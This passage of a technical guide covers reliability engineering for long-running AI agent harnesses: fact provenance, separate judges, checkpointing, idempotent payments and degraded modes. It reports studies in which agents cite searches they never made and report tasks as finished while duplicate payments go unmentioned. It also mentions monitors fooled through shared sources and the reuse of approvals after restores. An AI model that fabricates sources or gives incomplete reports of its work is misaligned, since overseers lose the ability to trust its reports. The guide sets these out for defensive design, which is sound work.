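  "source": "tool call 212, ledger.csv, version 9c1e",
  "read_at": "02:14",
  "lines_read": 1000,
  "status": "calculated from source",
  "used_in": ["draft email to finance"]
}
```

Ordinary software can check most of this. It can look up tool call 212 in the trajectory, confirm that the call read this version of the file, and compare the 1,000 lines with the file's actual length. When a fact turns out to be wrong, the last field shows which other work needs correction. Responses in Wang and colleagues' runs usually lacked this step.

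This control was the most direct one in 20 of their runs, more than any other control, mainly because it catches fabrications. If the harness compares citations with the log, it can detect when an agent cites a search it never made. *Vestrum* (2026), which searches for effective harness designs, arrived at a similar check on one of its benchmarks. That check compares each entry in the agent's notebook with source extracts, the original turns and an action log.

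A claim with a source can still be false, however, because the cited page may be wrong or the agent may have misread it. A bad decision based on accurate facts would also pass this check.

### A separate judge with fresh context

Agents check their own finished work, but they often miss errors or fail to fix them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) saved the state of each run at the agent's first complete solution and graded it separately. The ten agents then checked their solutions more than 99% of the time. They caught 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they caught, so checking corrected only about 30% of the wrong solutions.

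When an agent's check found no error, the solution was correct 52% of the time. A passed check is less reliable on harder tasks, because more of the first solutions are wrong. The averages imply that about 31% of the first solutions here were correct. If an agent got 90% right at first and its checks worked equally well, a solution that passed would be correct about 95% of the time.

A separate judge starts without the assumptions the agent has built up while working. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising checks, using seven coding models. In the best-performing group, a different model (always Qwen3.7-Plus) received the task and the agent's changes in a new context. It could run its own tests in the agent's sandbox but was not allowed to change the work. It reported its findings to the agent, which made the repairs.

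These judges raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on a command-line benchmark and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on a software benchmark. Results for single models varied, and a few got slightly worse. It remains unclear how much the judge should see, since adding the agent's full trajectory helped on the command-line tasks, but the best design for the software tasks showed the judge only the task and the changes.

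The judge needs the written terms, because it can't notice that an agent has broken a rule it was never given. Zhao and colleagues had a model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already past recovery. It caught 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it was given only the task's name and 29% when it was also given the core requirements.

Judges that only read the record are less reliable. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, none of six leading models located the first mistake in more than a third of the software or command-line runs. On software runs, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of failures but also flagged many correct runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 32% of failures. A small model the team trained for this purpose did better. When it chose among several attempts at each task, success on the command-line benchmark rose from 82% to 90%, though this requires paying for all the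 attempts.

The operator can reduce false alarms by asking the judge to attach evidence to each finding, such as a command that fails or a line in the source that contradicts the agent. The harness can then rerun the command before it sends the agent back to work.

### Why repeated checks miss the same error

Suppose a 24-hour run matched the medians in Wang and colleagues' study, with its steps spread evenly over the day. An error would occur after about 4.3 hours (0.18 × 24) and surface about 16 hours later (0.67 × 24), and the agent would have kept building on it in the meantime.

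With an added hourly check that catches 60% of errors, close to the rate at which Luo and colleagues' agents caught their own, an error occurs on average half an hour before the next check. If each check independently has a 60% chance of catching the error, it survives an average of 1/0.6 − 1 = 0.67 checks, which adds 0.67 hours. The average detection delay is then about 1.2 hours.

But a check that missed an error at 5 a.m. will often miss it again at 6 a.m., because neither the check nor the error has changed. In the extreme case, the check detects 60% of errors at the first attempt and never detects the other 40%, so the average delay is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 16.1, or 6.7 hours. Real checks will fall in between.

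The same applies to two different checks:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 40% of errors and they fail independently, 16% of errors get past both. If the second check misses 90% of the errors that got past the first, 36% get past both, so adding the second check barely helps. The operator therefore needs to know what share of the errors missed by the first check the second one catches, and the second check's overall accuracy doesn't show this.

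A panel of AI judges is worth fewer independent judges than it has members, because the models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Both panels judged individual texts rather than long runs, but models that make the same errors on short texts may well do so on long records too.

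It helps more to vary the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses one model as both worker and checker, and the checker has to test each claim against the environment even when several attempts agree on it.

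For the accounting agent, one check could count the ledger lines, another could compare the total with the bank's figure, and a fresh judge could compare the draft email with the original request. If three judges all read the agent's 1,000-line copy instead, they would probably approve the same wrong total.

### Anthropic's evaluator harness

Anthropic tested a separate evaluator on larger projects in March 2026. *Harness design for long-running application development* describes three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator uses the running program in a browser as a person would.

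The first test was a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, which the planner expanded into 16 features over ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for the level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator graded several aspects of each stage, and the stage failed if any grade was below its minimum. It found, for example, that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the two ends of the mouse movement.

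| Version | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, game maker | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but characters in the game didn't respond to input |
| Full harness, game maker | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the player |
| Simplified harness, music program | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | The main parts worked, but the program was far from professional quality |

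According to the published figures, the full harness took 18 times as long as the single agent and cost 22 times as much. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the planner also specified a much larger program. Each version ran only once, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but then concluded that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer went through several rounds of reading its logs for decisions that seemed wrong and changing its prompt. The evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features, but Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

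For the music program, the simplified harness used a newer model and evaluated the whole program instead of each stage. The first evaluation found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button didn't capture any sound. The three evaluations took 25 minutes and cost $10.39, about 8% of the total cost. The two rounds of building after the first two evaluations cost another $42.77. A budget for checks therefore has to cover repairs too, which cost about four times as much here.

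### When a check is worth its cost

In Zhang and colleagues' study, a separate judge and the resulting repairs raised the cost by 13% to 25% on the command-line benchmark and by at most 4% on the software benchmark. At the command-line rates, a $60 run would cost $7.80 to $15 more. Since the success rate rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, each additional successful run would cost about $80 to $250. That is reasonable if an engineer loses half a day when an overnight run fails, but too much if someone can simply restart the job in the morning.

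Having the harness reject the agent's first claim to be finished and tell it to continue was less cost-effective. On the same benchmark, this raised the success rate by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points but increased the cost by 60% to 76%. For a run that costs $60, that is at least $600 per additional success. Reminders during the work cost little and raised the success rate on that benchmark by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 points. Without such prompting, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits.

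A judge isn't always worth having. In one setting in *Vestrum*, adding a separate reviewer improved none of the hidden test results and made the run cost 2.1 times as much. Anthropic found its evaluator useful on tasks that the model couldn't do reliably alone and a waste on easier ones. False alarms are part of the reason. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of the correct software runs. If it judged an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, only about one in seven alarms would be real, and each false alarm could lead the agent to change work that was already right.

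The harness can run the tests and check the fingerprints of protected files, the line counts and the sources after every saved version, because these checks need no model and use little compute. A model judge is better used at the end of each milestone and before any irreversible action. In the accounting example, that means before the email is sent, while a wrong total can still be corrected.

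## Restarting after a failure without repeating actions

A check before an irreversible action doesn't help if the harness crashes during the action. Suppose the accounting agent also pays suppliers. It asks the bank to pay a supplier $500, and the machine loses power before the bank's answer arrives. The restarted agent finds no result in its log, so it may pay the supplier twice if it sends the payment again, or not at all if it moves on to the next invoice.

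### The steps of a restart

A safe restart takes six steps:

1. Detect the failure, for example when heartbeats stop.
2. Fence off the old worker (the running copy of the harness) so that it can no longer act.
3. Load the latest checkpoint, a saved state from which the run can resume.
4. Compare the checkpoint with the real world, because files, accounts and messages may have changed since.
5. Find every action that started but has no recorded result, and establish what happened to it.
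6. Continue with the next step.

Fencing is necessary because a watchdog can't distinguish a dead worker from one it has lost contact with. If a network fault cuts off a healthy worker for ten minutes, the watchdog starts a second one, and both may then pay the same invoices. To prevent this, the operator can number the workers in order and have the gateway and the database accept requests only from the newest. In *Durable AI Loops*, Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) describe a ready-made version in their product Restate, which allows only one running instance per session. Neither method stops a background script that has its own key, like dev112's, so the operator's software should also withdraw the old worker's credentials and stop everything in its control group.

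Loading a checkpoint restores the agent's own records but not the world outside. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of state, each of which needs a different repair:

| State | Example | Repair after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data with saved versions | Code in git | Restore the earlier version |
| Outside effects without versions | A payment | Make up for it with another action, such as a refund |
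| Results calculated from other data | A monthly report | Calculate them again |
| The model's context | Reasoning behind a half-finished plan | Prompt the model again, which may lead to a different plan |

Restoring the agent's state perfectly would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied.

### Supervisors and crash loops

A supervisor is a program that starts the harness and restarts it whenever it stops unexpectedly. Restarting works well if the cause was temporary. But if the harness crashes because of something in its saved state, such as a damaged file, it loads the same state after every restart and crashes again, which engineers call a crash loop.

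Suppose each restart sends the model 500,000 tokens before the next crash, which costs 50 cents at $1 per million tokens. A supervisor that restarts the harness every five seconds would restart it 5,760 times in eight hours and spend $2,880. If it instead waits 10 seconds before the first restart and doubles the delay each time, up to a maximum of five minutes, it restarts the harness about 100 times and spends $50. It still recovers quickly from short faults. For example, if a database needs two minutes to come back, the fourth restart succeeds after 150 seconds. Adding a small random change to each delay keeps many agents from reconnecting to a recovering service at the same time.

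Repeated restarts won't fix a permanent fault, so the supervisor also needs a cap on how many it attempts. With a cap of six, it stops after about ten minutes and $3, keeps the saved state for inspection and calls the contact. Some faults justify stopping immediately, such as an expired credential, which a restart won't renew.

It is safer to reset the restart count only once the agent has got past the step where it crashed. If the supervisor resets it whenever the harness has run for ten minutes, an agent that crashes on the same step every 20 minutes never reaches the cap. Before giving up, the supervisor can also try an older checkpoint once, in case the newest one contains the cause of the crash.

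### Planned restarts

Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed countering software ageing by restarting a program before it fails. A planned restart is much safer than a crash because the harness can finish its current action and save its state before exiting, so no action is left with an unknown outcome.

Programs written by AI age as well. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools each write four small web services, with a different programming language for each tool. All twelve programs passed their functional tests and then ran under constant load for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly while 11 of them were running, though the researchers measured the memory of the whole machine, so some of the growth may come from the operating system. A published excerpt from one program, an image converter, deletes temporary files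 only if the conversion succeeds, so every failed conversion leaves files behind. Comparable programs by human developers also aged, some of them faster.

The steepest rise in memory use was 4.4 megabytes an hour, or about 3.2 gigabytes in 30 days. At that rate, a machine with 2 gigabytes to spare would run out in 19 days, so a weekly restart would be enough. A program that leaks 200 megabytes an hour would use up the same memory in ten hours, partway through a one-day run. If a restart takes two minutes, restarting every six hours takes up about 0.6% of the time.

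Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six model server set-ups for 36 hours each. All six leaked memory, but the three main set-ups would lose only about 1 to 110 megabytes in 30 days, and users would have noticed nothing. Each set-up ran only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but leaks this small don't justify restarting a self-hosted model server every night.

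A restart leaves the agent's notes and database as they were, so these still need a clean-up job like Cloudflare's.

### How often to save

Each checkpoint takes time, but longer gaps between checkpoints mean that a crash destroys more work. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Between two failures, the run saves M/T times, which takes CM/T in total. A crash destroys half an interval of work on average, or T/2. The time lost per failure is therefore

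CM/T + T/2 + the time to restart

The restart time is the same for every interval. The rest is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

J. W. Young published this approximation in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give this shorter derivation. With C = 30 seconds and M = 8 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 0.5 × 480), or about 22 minutes:

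| Interval | Time spent saving | Time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 22 minutes | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 60 minutes | 0.8% | 6.3% | 7.1% |

The operator needs only a rough estimate of M, since any interval between 15 and 32 minutes loses less than 5%. Saxena and colleagues also derive a version that accounts for restart time, but a five-minute restart changes the result by less than a minute.

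One analysis puts the best checkpoint interval slightly above the detection delay when errors take longer to detect than the time between checkpoints. But its formula counts the delay only in whole intervals, so a delay shorter than one interval counts as zero. If the run has to redo everything since the fault, the delay adds the same loss whatever the interval, so it doesn't change which interval is best. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reaches the same conclusion.

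Saxena and colleagues are right, though, that a harness needs to keep more than one checkpoint when errors take a long time to detect. In the earlier example, a wrong decision surfaced 16 hours later. A harness that saves every 22 minutes would have made about 44 checkpoints by then, all containing the error. If it kept only the latest ten, the operator would have to start from scratch.

Many agents can save in much less than 30 seconds, because the harness only has to add a few lines to a log. If a save takes a tenth of a second, the formula gives an interval of 76 seconds, so an agent that takes one turn a minute might as well save after every turn.

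### Saving before and after every outside action

Young's approximation counts repeated work only as lost time. That is reasonable for calculations, but an agent that repeats 20 minutes of payments also loses money. The harness therefore has to save its state before and after every action that affects the outside world, whatever interval between saves the formula gives.

Before the payment, the harness records the supplier, the amount and an idempotency key. This is a label on a request that lets the receiving service carry it out only once, however often it arrives. After the payment, the harness records the bank's answer. A restarted harness can then find one of three situations:

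| In the log | What happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | It never sent the payment | Continues normally |
| Only the record from before | Unknown | Asks the bank, or resends the request with the same key |
| Both records | The bank answered | Uses the recorded answer |

Without the record from before the payment, the first two situations would look the same.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what each of these safeguards does. Xu replayed stored decisions from two models, interrupted the resulting actions in ten ways and kept a separate record of what happened at the target. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never repeated an action, while three simpler systems each repeated actions in 117 trials.

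Xu then removed one part of the full system at a time. Without the log, the target still rejected duplicates, but the system had no record of completing any of the 170 actions that had taken effect. It recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full system recovered in all 300. When the system kept its log but didn't query the target after a crash, it again made no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes in that test remained unknown. Keys alone would therefore keep the accounting agent from paying twice, but it might never get confirmation that the payment went through.

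The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The trials made no live model calls, so this compares only the record-keeping. The difference would hardly affect an agent that waits several seconds for each model decision.

A restarted agent can repeat actions and still produce the correct final output. *Nexus* (2026) reports 24 runs in which the agent crashed just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages. All 24 produced the right output, but the service recorded 174 effects, 30 more than the 144 needed. The six runs that combined a log with keys the service used to detect repeated requests had no repeated effects.

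If the service doesn't accept idempotency keys and offers no way to check whether an action went through, someone has to decide whether to risk repeating the action or omitting it. By default, the system in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) stops and waits for the operator, who may declare the action abandoned and allow a retry. Retrying can duplicate at most the actions that were in progress at the crash, so an agent that sends ten payments at once risks ten duplicates, compared with one if it sends them one at a time.

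An overnight run can set the doubtful payment aside until morning and continue with invoices that don't depend on it. *KedgeFlow* (2026) adds that the budget for such an action should stay reserved until there is evidence that the action had no effect. Otherwise, the agent could spend the $500 on something else just before the bank carries out the payment.

### Durable execution and changing answers

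Durable execution automates much of this record-keeping. After a crash, it replays a log of completed steps instead of carrying them out again. The software company Temporal (2025) explains how this works for agents in *Of course you can build dynamic AI agents with Temporal*. The program consists of a "workflow", which contains the agent loop, and "activities", which include every call to a model, a tool or another service. Temporal stores the result of each activity.

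After a crash, a new worker runs the workflow from the beginning. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, the worker compares each request in the workflow with the stored history and uses the stored result if there is one. When it reaches the end of the history, it resumes running activities.

The workflow has to be deterministic, meaning the same results must always lead to the same requests in the same order. If a workflow read the computer's clock directly, it might take a different path on replay, and its requests would no longer match the history. Temporal therefore supplies the time from its records.

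A language model breaks this rule because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that this happens with hosted models even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which changes with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time.

Temporal gives the example of an agent that books flights for a ski trip to Whistler in Canada and crashes before finding a hotel. If it starts again from the beginning, it may book flights to Japan. With durable execution, the model call is an activity whose result is saved in the history, so the new worker reads the choice of Whistler from there and continues with the hotel.

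The log keeps completed steps from being repeated, but it can't contain the result of a step that the crash interrupted. If the bank made the payment but the worker crashed before storing the bank's response, the software may run the step again. *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026*, a practitioner's overview, notes that workflow software by default runs each step at least once, and possibly more often.

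With ordinary code, the second request would be identical to the first, and its key would prevent a duplicate payment. But if the worker also lost the model's decision, the model has to decide again and may word the request differently or make up a new key. The bank then treats it as a new payment. The harness should therefore save the model's exact tool call and its key before sending anything, and resend the saved request after a crash without asking the model again.

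Running several tool calls at once causes another difficulty because the calls may finish in a different order on replay. Ewen and colleagues say that Restate needs extra code to handle this.

### Two proofs about a payment that times out

An agent can be unsure whether a payment went through even if it hasn't crashed, because the bank's response can get lost while the agent keeps running. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that the seemingly obvious solution, checking whether the first payment went through, can't always work.

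Suppose the agent requests the $500 payment at 2:14, has no way to attach a key, and receives no answer. The network may have lost the request, in which case the bank will never make the payment. Or the request may be waiting in a queue, in which case the bank will make the payment at 4:00. Until then, the account statement shows no payment in either case.

Suppose the agent follows a rule that always gets the supplier paid within an hour if the request was lost. In that case, it must send a second request by 3:14. But until 4:00, the agent can't tell whether the first request was lost or is waiting in the queue, so it also sends a second request when the first is in the queue. The bank carries out both, and the supplier receives $1,000. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent waits a day, the request could be in the queue for two days.

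The proof still allows two solutions. An agent can ask a person instead of completing the payment itself, or the bank can guarantee a maximum delay. If the bank discards requests after 10 minutes and its statement is never more than 5 minutes out of date, the agent can wait until 2:29, read the statement and safely send the payment again if it isn't listed.

Li's second proof shows that keys solve the problem. The agent sends the payment request with a key and repeats the identical request until it receives an answer. All copies have the same key, including any stuck in a queue, so the bank carries out at most one of them. The agent doesn't stop until it gets an answer, so the bank also carries out at least one, which means it makes exactly one payment.

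The proof assumes that the bank keeps the key. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours, it will treat a later retry as a new payment. The agent also needs the same key when it retries, so the harness saves it before the first attempt.

### What agents do in practice

Li also measured how often agents repeat actions, using a set of simulated services called LIMBO. The tasks include charging customers, announcing releases and sending emails. LIMBO can introduce twelve kinds of fault and records every effect, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agent's report. The study covers 25,930 attempts with nine models in a simple harness and in three production harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

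When a confirmation was lost, the six frontier models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated only 0.5% of the writes (actions that change something). The two weaker models that Li pooled for comparison duplicated 18%. When the request was still on its way, the frontier models checked, found nothing, retried and produced a duplicate in 56% of attempts. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, and the agent received a normal confirmation, so it had no reason to suspect a problem.

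These percentages apply to attempts in which LIMBO introduced the fault, and the fault is rare in ordinary use. If one write in a thousand timed out while the request was still on its way, an agent making 2,000 writes a month would have about two such timeouts and one duplicate.

Only a few of LIMBO's services normally accept keys. When Li made every write accept a key, agents used keys in 98% of attempts, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. The choice of harness made little difference.

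Waiting before the check worked only when the delay was short and known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, a harness that waited 120 seconds completed 99% of tasks without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness that waited up to an hour completed only 84% without duplicates, and the average task took 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys automatically completed 94% without duplicates, and the average task took a minute and a half.

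Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of ordinary writes when they could look up the result in an outdated source, but 13% when they had no way to check, because they then usually asked the simulated operator for help. An unattended agent may not get an answer until morning, but the agents didn't produce more duplicates when Li tested this.

Many programming libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout without notifying the program that uses them. Turning on these retries cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%, because the library sent the second request before the model received notice of the first timeout. Operators should turn automatic retries off for every write that has no key.

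Instructing a model to carry out each action exactly once can help a little. Li's tasks included this instruction. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, mainly among weaker models, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in transit.

In 90% of the attempts with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An operator who reads only the morning report will therefore miss most duplicates. A separate program has to compare the bank's list of payments with the invoices.

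### Who should create the key

LIMBO's agents usually reused their keys, but they could still see the first request in their context. An agent that has restarted or rewritten its plan may not be able to see that request. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a study of crashes in which agents created new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Trofimov and Novikov studied agents that write a block of code containing several actions. If the third action fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites the whole block and runs it again. In a sample of recorded runs on simulated apps, they confirmed 145 such partial failures and could judge what followed in 143. The agent then did harm in 30 of those 143, and the estimated rate is 25% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Most of the models date from before 2026, and one older configuration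 accounts for more than half of the confirmed cases, so newer agents may do better.

Twenty of the 30 cases involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and ordinary duplicate detection doesn't cover these. In a small test with one model, requiring the model to supply a key for every action didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated action a new key.

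The harness could instead calculate the key from the request's content, so that identical requests have the same key. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, this would have matched all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent may have to add the same product to a shopping cart again after emptying the cart.

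The practitioner's overview recommends deriving the key from the session and tool call identifiers. This works as long as the harness resends the saved call. If the model generates the call again, the new call gets a new identifier and therefore a new key. For payments, an invoice number is a better basis, because it stays the same however the model words the request, and each invoice should be paid only once.

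It is also safer for the harness, rather than the model, to decide whether to retry. In one test in *RetryBench* (2026), two OpenAI models retried less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions, although the order should make no difference.

### When someone exploits a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring the state from before the deletion brings back the approval with no record that it was used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ACRFence* that outsiders or employees could abuse this to repeat a payment or use an approval for something else. In their tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

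Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions where a restore can't change it. When a restored agent repeats a logged action, ACRFence returns the recorded result. If the new action differs in substance, such as having a different recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. A language model compares the requests and could make mistakes. The researchers haven't yet tested the system.

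They did test a simpler protection, in which the service that accepts approvals keeps its own list of those already used. The service rejected every attempt to reuse an approval, whatever the restored agent's records contained.

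## Choosing what still works when something fails

Restarting the harness doesn't help when the harness is healthy but something it depends on has failed. The bank's payment service may be down, the model provider may be rejecting half of all calls, or the budget may be almost gone. Stopping the whole run would needlessly stop work that could still go ahead, but carrying on as usual could do damage.

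Graceful degradation is a planned reduction in function or quality that keeps the rest of a system working. For example, Google Search searches a smaller part of its index when it is overloaded, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. An agent that makes payments needs a similar plan that covers its permissions as well as its speed.

### A ladder of modes

Suppose the accounting agent uses ten parallel workers to read invoices, compares the invoices with the ledger, pays suppliers and emails a report to the finance department. Its operator could define five modes:

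| Mode | Trigger | What the harness switches off | Who gets a notice | Condition for going back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | All checks pass at the start | Nothing | Nobody | Already at the top |
| Reduced | More than 20% of the last 50 model calls failed | Six of the ten workers; a cheaper model sorts the invoices | Nobody until the morning report | Fewer than 5% of the last 50 calls failed; workers then return one at a time |
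| Read-only | The bank's service fails, or a payment has an unknown outcome | Payments and emails, which the agent now only drafts | The contact, by message | The bank's service works and every earlier payment has a known outcome |
| Paused, state saved | No model has been available for 15 minutes, or all remaining work needs approval | All workers and model calls | The contact, by message | Three test calls in a row succeed, or the contact answers |
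| Stopped | The run reaches a hard limit or breaks an invariant | Everything, including the run's credentials | The contact, by phone | A person finds the cause and starts a new run |

The harness measures the triggers and changes the mode, because an agent that is making mistakes is a poor judge of whether it should keep its permissions. The agent may ask for a lower mode at any time, but it can't move itself to a higher one. The harness can also skip intermediate modes when lowering the mode, such as by stopping the run immediately if a protected file changes.

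If the bank's service fails at 1 a.m., an invoice-paying agent in read-only mode can still read every invoice and draft every payment, so in the morning a person only has to review and approve them. The harness should withdraw the agent's payment credential in this mode, because the agent could ignore an instruction not to pay.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends keeping degraded modes simple. These modes rarely run, so nobody has much experience with them, and code that rarely runs often doesn't work. Complicated triggers can also push a healthy system into a degraded mode, so the operator needs a quick way to override the triggers.

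### Why going back up needs a stricter condition

If the harness used the same threshold in both directions, it would keep switching between modes. Suppose 10% of model calls fail all night, and the harness checks each new batch of 50. With a single threshold of 10%, chance variation alone would change the mode about 28 times in 60 batches. With the thresholds in the table, 20% to step down a mode and 5% to step back up, the mode would change about once.

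A reduced mode can also stop the failures without fixing their cause. Suppose the provider allows 100 calls a minute and ten workers make 20 each, so the provider rejects half of them. If the harness cuts back to four workers, they make 80 calls a minute and the rejections stop. If it then restarts the other six all at once, half of the calls fail again. If it instead adds one worker at a time, and removes the newest when failures rise above 5%, it settles at five workers.

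An overloaded service may also handle much less than it could before it failed. In Google's example, a service works at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes, because the few servers still running have to handle all of it, and each restarted server fails again almost immediately. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. If a company's agents all resume at full speed when a provider comes back, they could help bring it down again.

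### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a switch in software that stops calls to a failing service and later tests whether it has recovered. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the idea popular. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
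- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service, until a timer runs out.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial calls through. It closes after a set number of successes in a row, but a single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

Suppose the accounting agent has 200 invoices and looks up each supplier in a database that has stopped responding. If each lookup times out after a minute and the harness tries three times per invoice, the agent spends ten hours waiting. A circuit breaker that stops the lookups after five timeouts limits the initial wait to five minutes.

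The timer can start at a few seconds and grow to several minutes if the trial calls keep failing. The breaker keeps switching between open and half-open if the timer is too short, and a long timer can block calls to a service that has already recovered. Some services' error messages include how long to wait, which the breaker can use as the timer.

The number of errors that opens a circuit breaker can depend on the kind of error. Fowler suggests, for example, ten timeouts but only three failed connections. Some errors shouldn't count, such as a bank's service rejecting an invalid account number, because the service is still working. Each service also needs its own breaker, because a shared one could block a healthy service when another fails.

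For an agent, the trial call should be harmless, such as a request for the account balance. A payment would be a poor test because it could leave another transaction with an unknown outcome.

Because an open circuit breaker makes calls fail quickly, the agent could go through all 200 invoices in a few minutes, mark each one as failed and report that it has finished. Software that uses a breaker therefore needs a plan for when the breaker opens. Fowler's examples are queuing a card authorisation for later or showing slightly old data. The accounting agent could queue its payments too, but it shouldn't use yesterday's balance to decide whether the company can afford them. If the remaining work depends on the unavailable service, the harness should pause the run.

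### How retries multiply

Retrying is a sensible response to a brief fault, but when several layers of software retry independently, the attempts multiply. In Google's example, three layers of software sit above an overloaded database. If each layer makes up to four attempts, one user click can lead to 64 requests to the database (4 × 4 × 4).

An agent can easily have three such layers. The programming library sends each request up to four times, the tool calls the library up to four times, and the model calls the tool up to four times. If all 64 requests time out after 30 seconds each, the agent spends 32 minutes on one lookup, but its trajectory shows only four tool calls.

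Retries can also keep an overload going. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later, when another 10,100 new requests arrive. The service now receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing even though the number of new requests each second hasn't changed.

Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits on retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client (a program that sends requests) retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a service is rejecting most requests, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic almost triple, but adding the 10% limit keeps the increase to about 10%.

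Only the layer directly above the failing service should retry. If its attempts fail, it returns an error marked as final so that the layers above don't retry. In the accounting agent, the tool could try a read, or a write with an idempotency key, up to three times, with the library's own retries turned off. If no attempt succeeds, the model receives a final error, and the circuit breaker rejects the call if the model repeats it anyway.

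Parallel workers need a shared retry budget, because ten workers that each stay within their own limit can still overload a service together. A long run also needs a limit on total retries. For example, Google suggests a limit of 60 retries a minute for one process, but that would still allow 28,800 retries over eight hours.

### Matching the response to the failure

Repeating a request won't help if the request itself is wrong. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe a harness that first classifies a failure and then chooses a response to fit:

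| Failure | Recovery actions | When to escalate or stop |
|---|---|---|
| A tool times out or is unavailable | Retry after a delay, use an equivalent tool or plan around it | Timeouts continue, or no substitute exists |
| A tool call has invalid arguments | Repair the arguments or generate the call again | The tool keeps rejecting them |
| A tool returns incomplete output | Ask for a corrected output or use another tool | The output is still invalid |
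| The agent chose the wrong tool | Replan the step with fewer tools to choose from | It keeps choosing wrongly |
| Information is outdated or missing | Search again or use another source | The evidence is still too weak |
| Sources contradict each other | Check an independent source or ask for clarification | The budget runs out before the conflict is resolved |
| A check rejects the answer | Find evidence and write the answer again | The answer still fails the check |
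| The agent is in a loop | End the loop and replan from a stable checkpoint | The recovery budget runs out |

The harness tries small local repairs before it replans the whole task. It has separate budgets for retries, replanning, substitute tools, switches to a stronger model, delay and cost, and failed attempts count against them. When the budget runs out, it returns a partial result and notes what is missing, if that is safe. Otherwise it asks a person to step in or stops.

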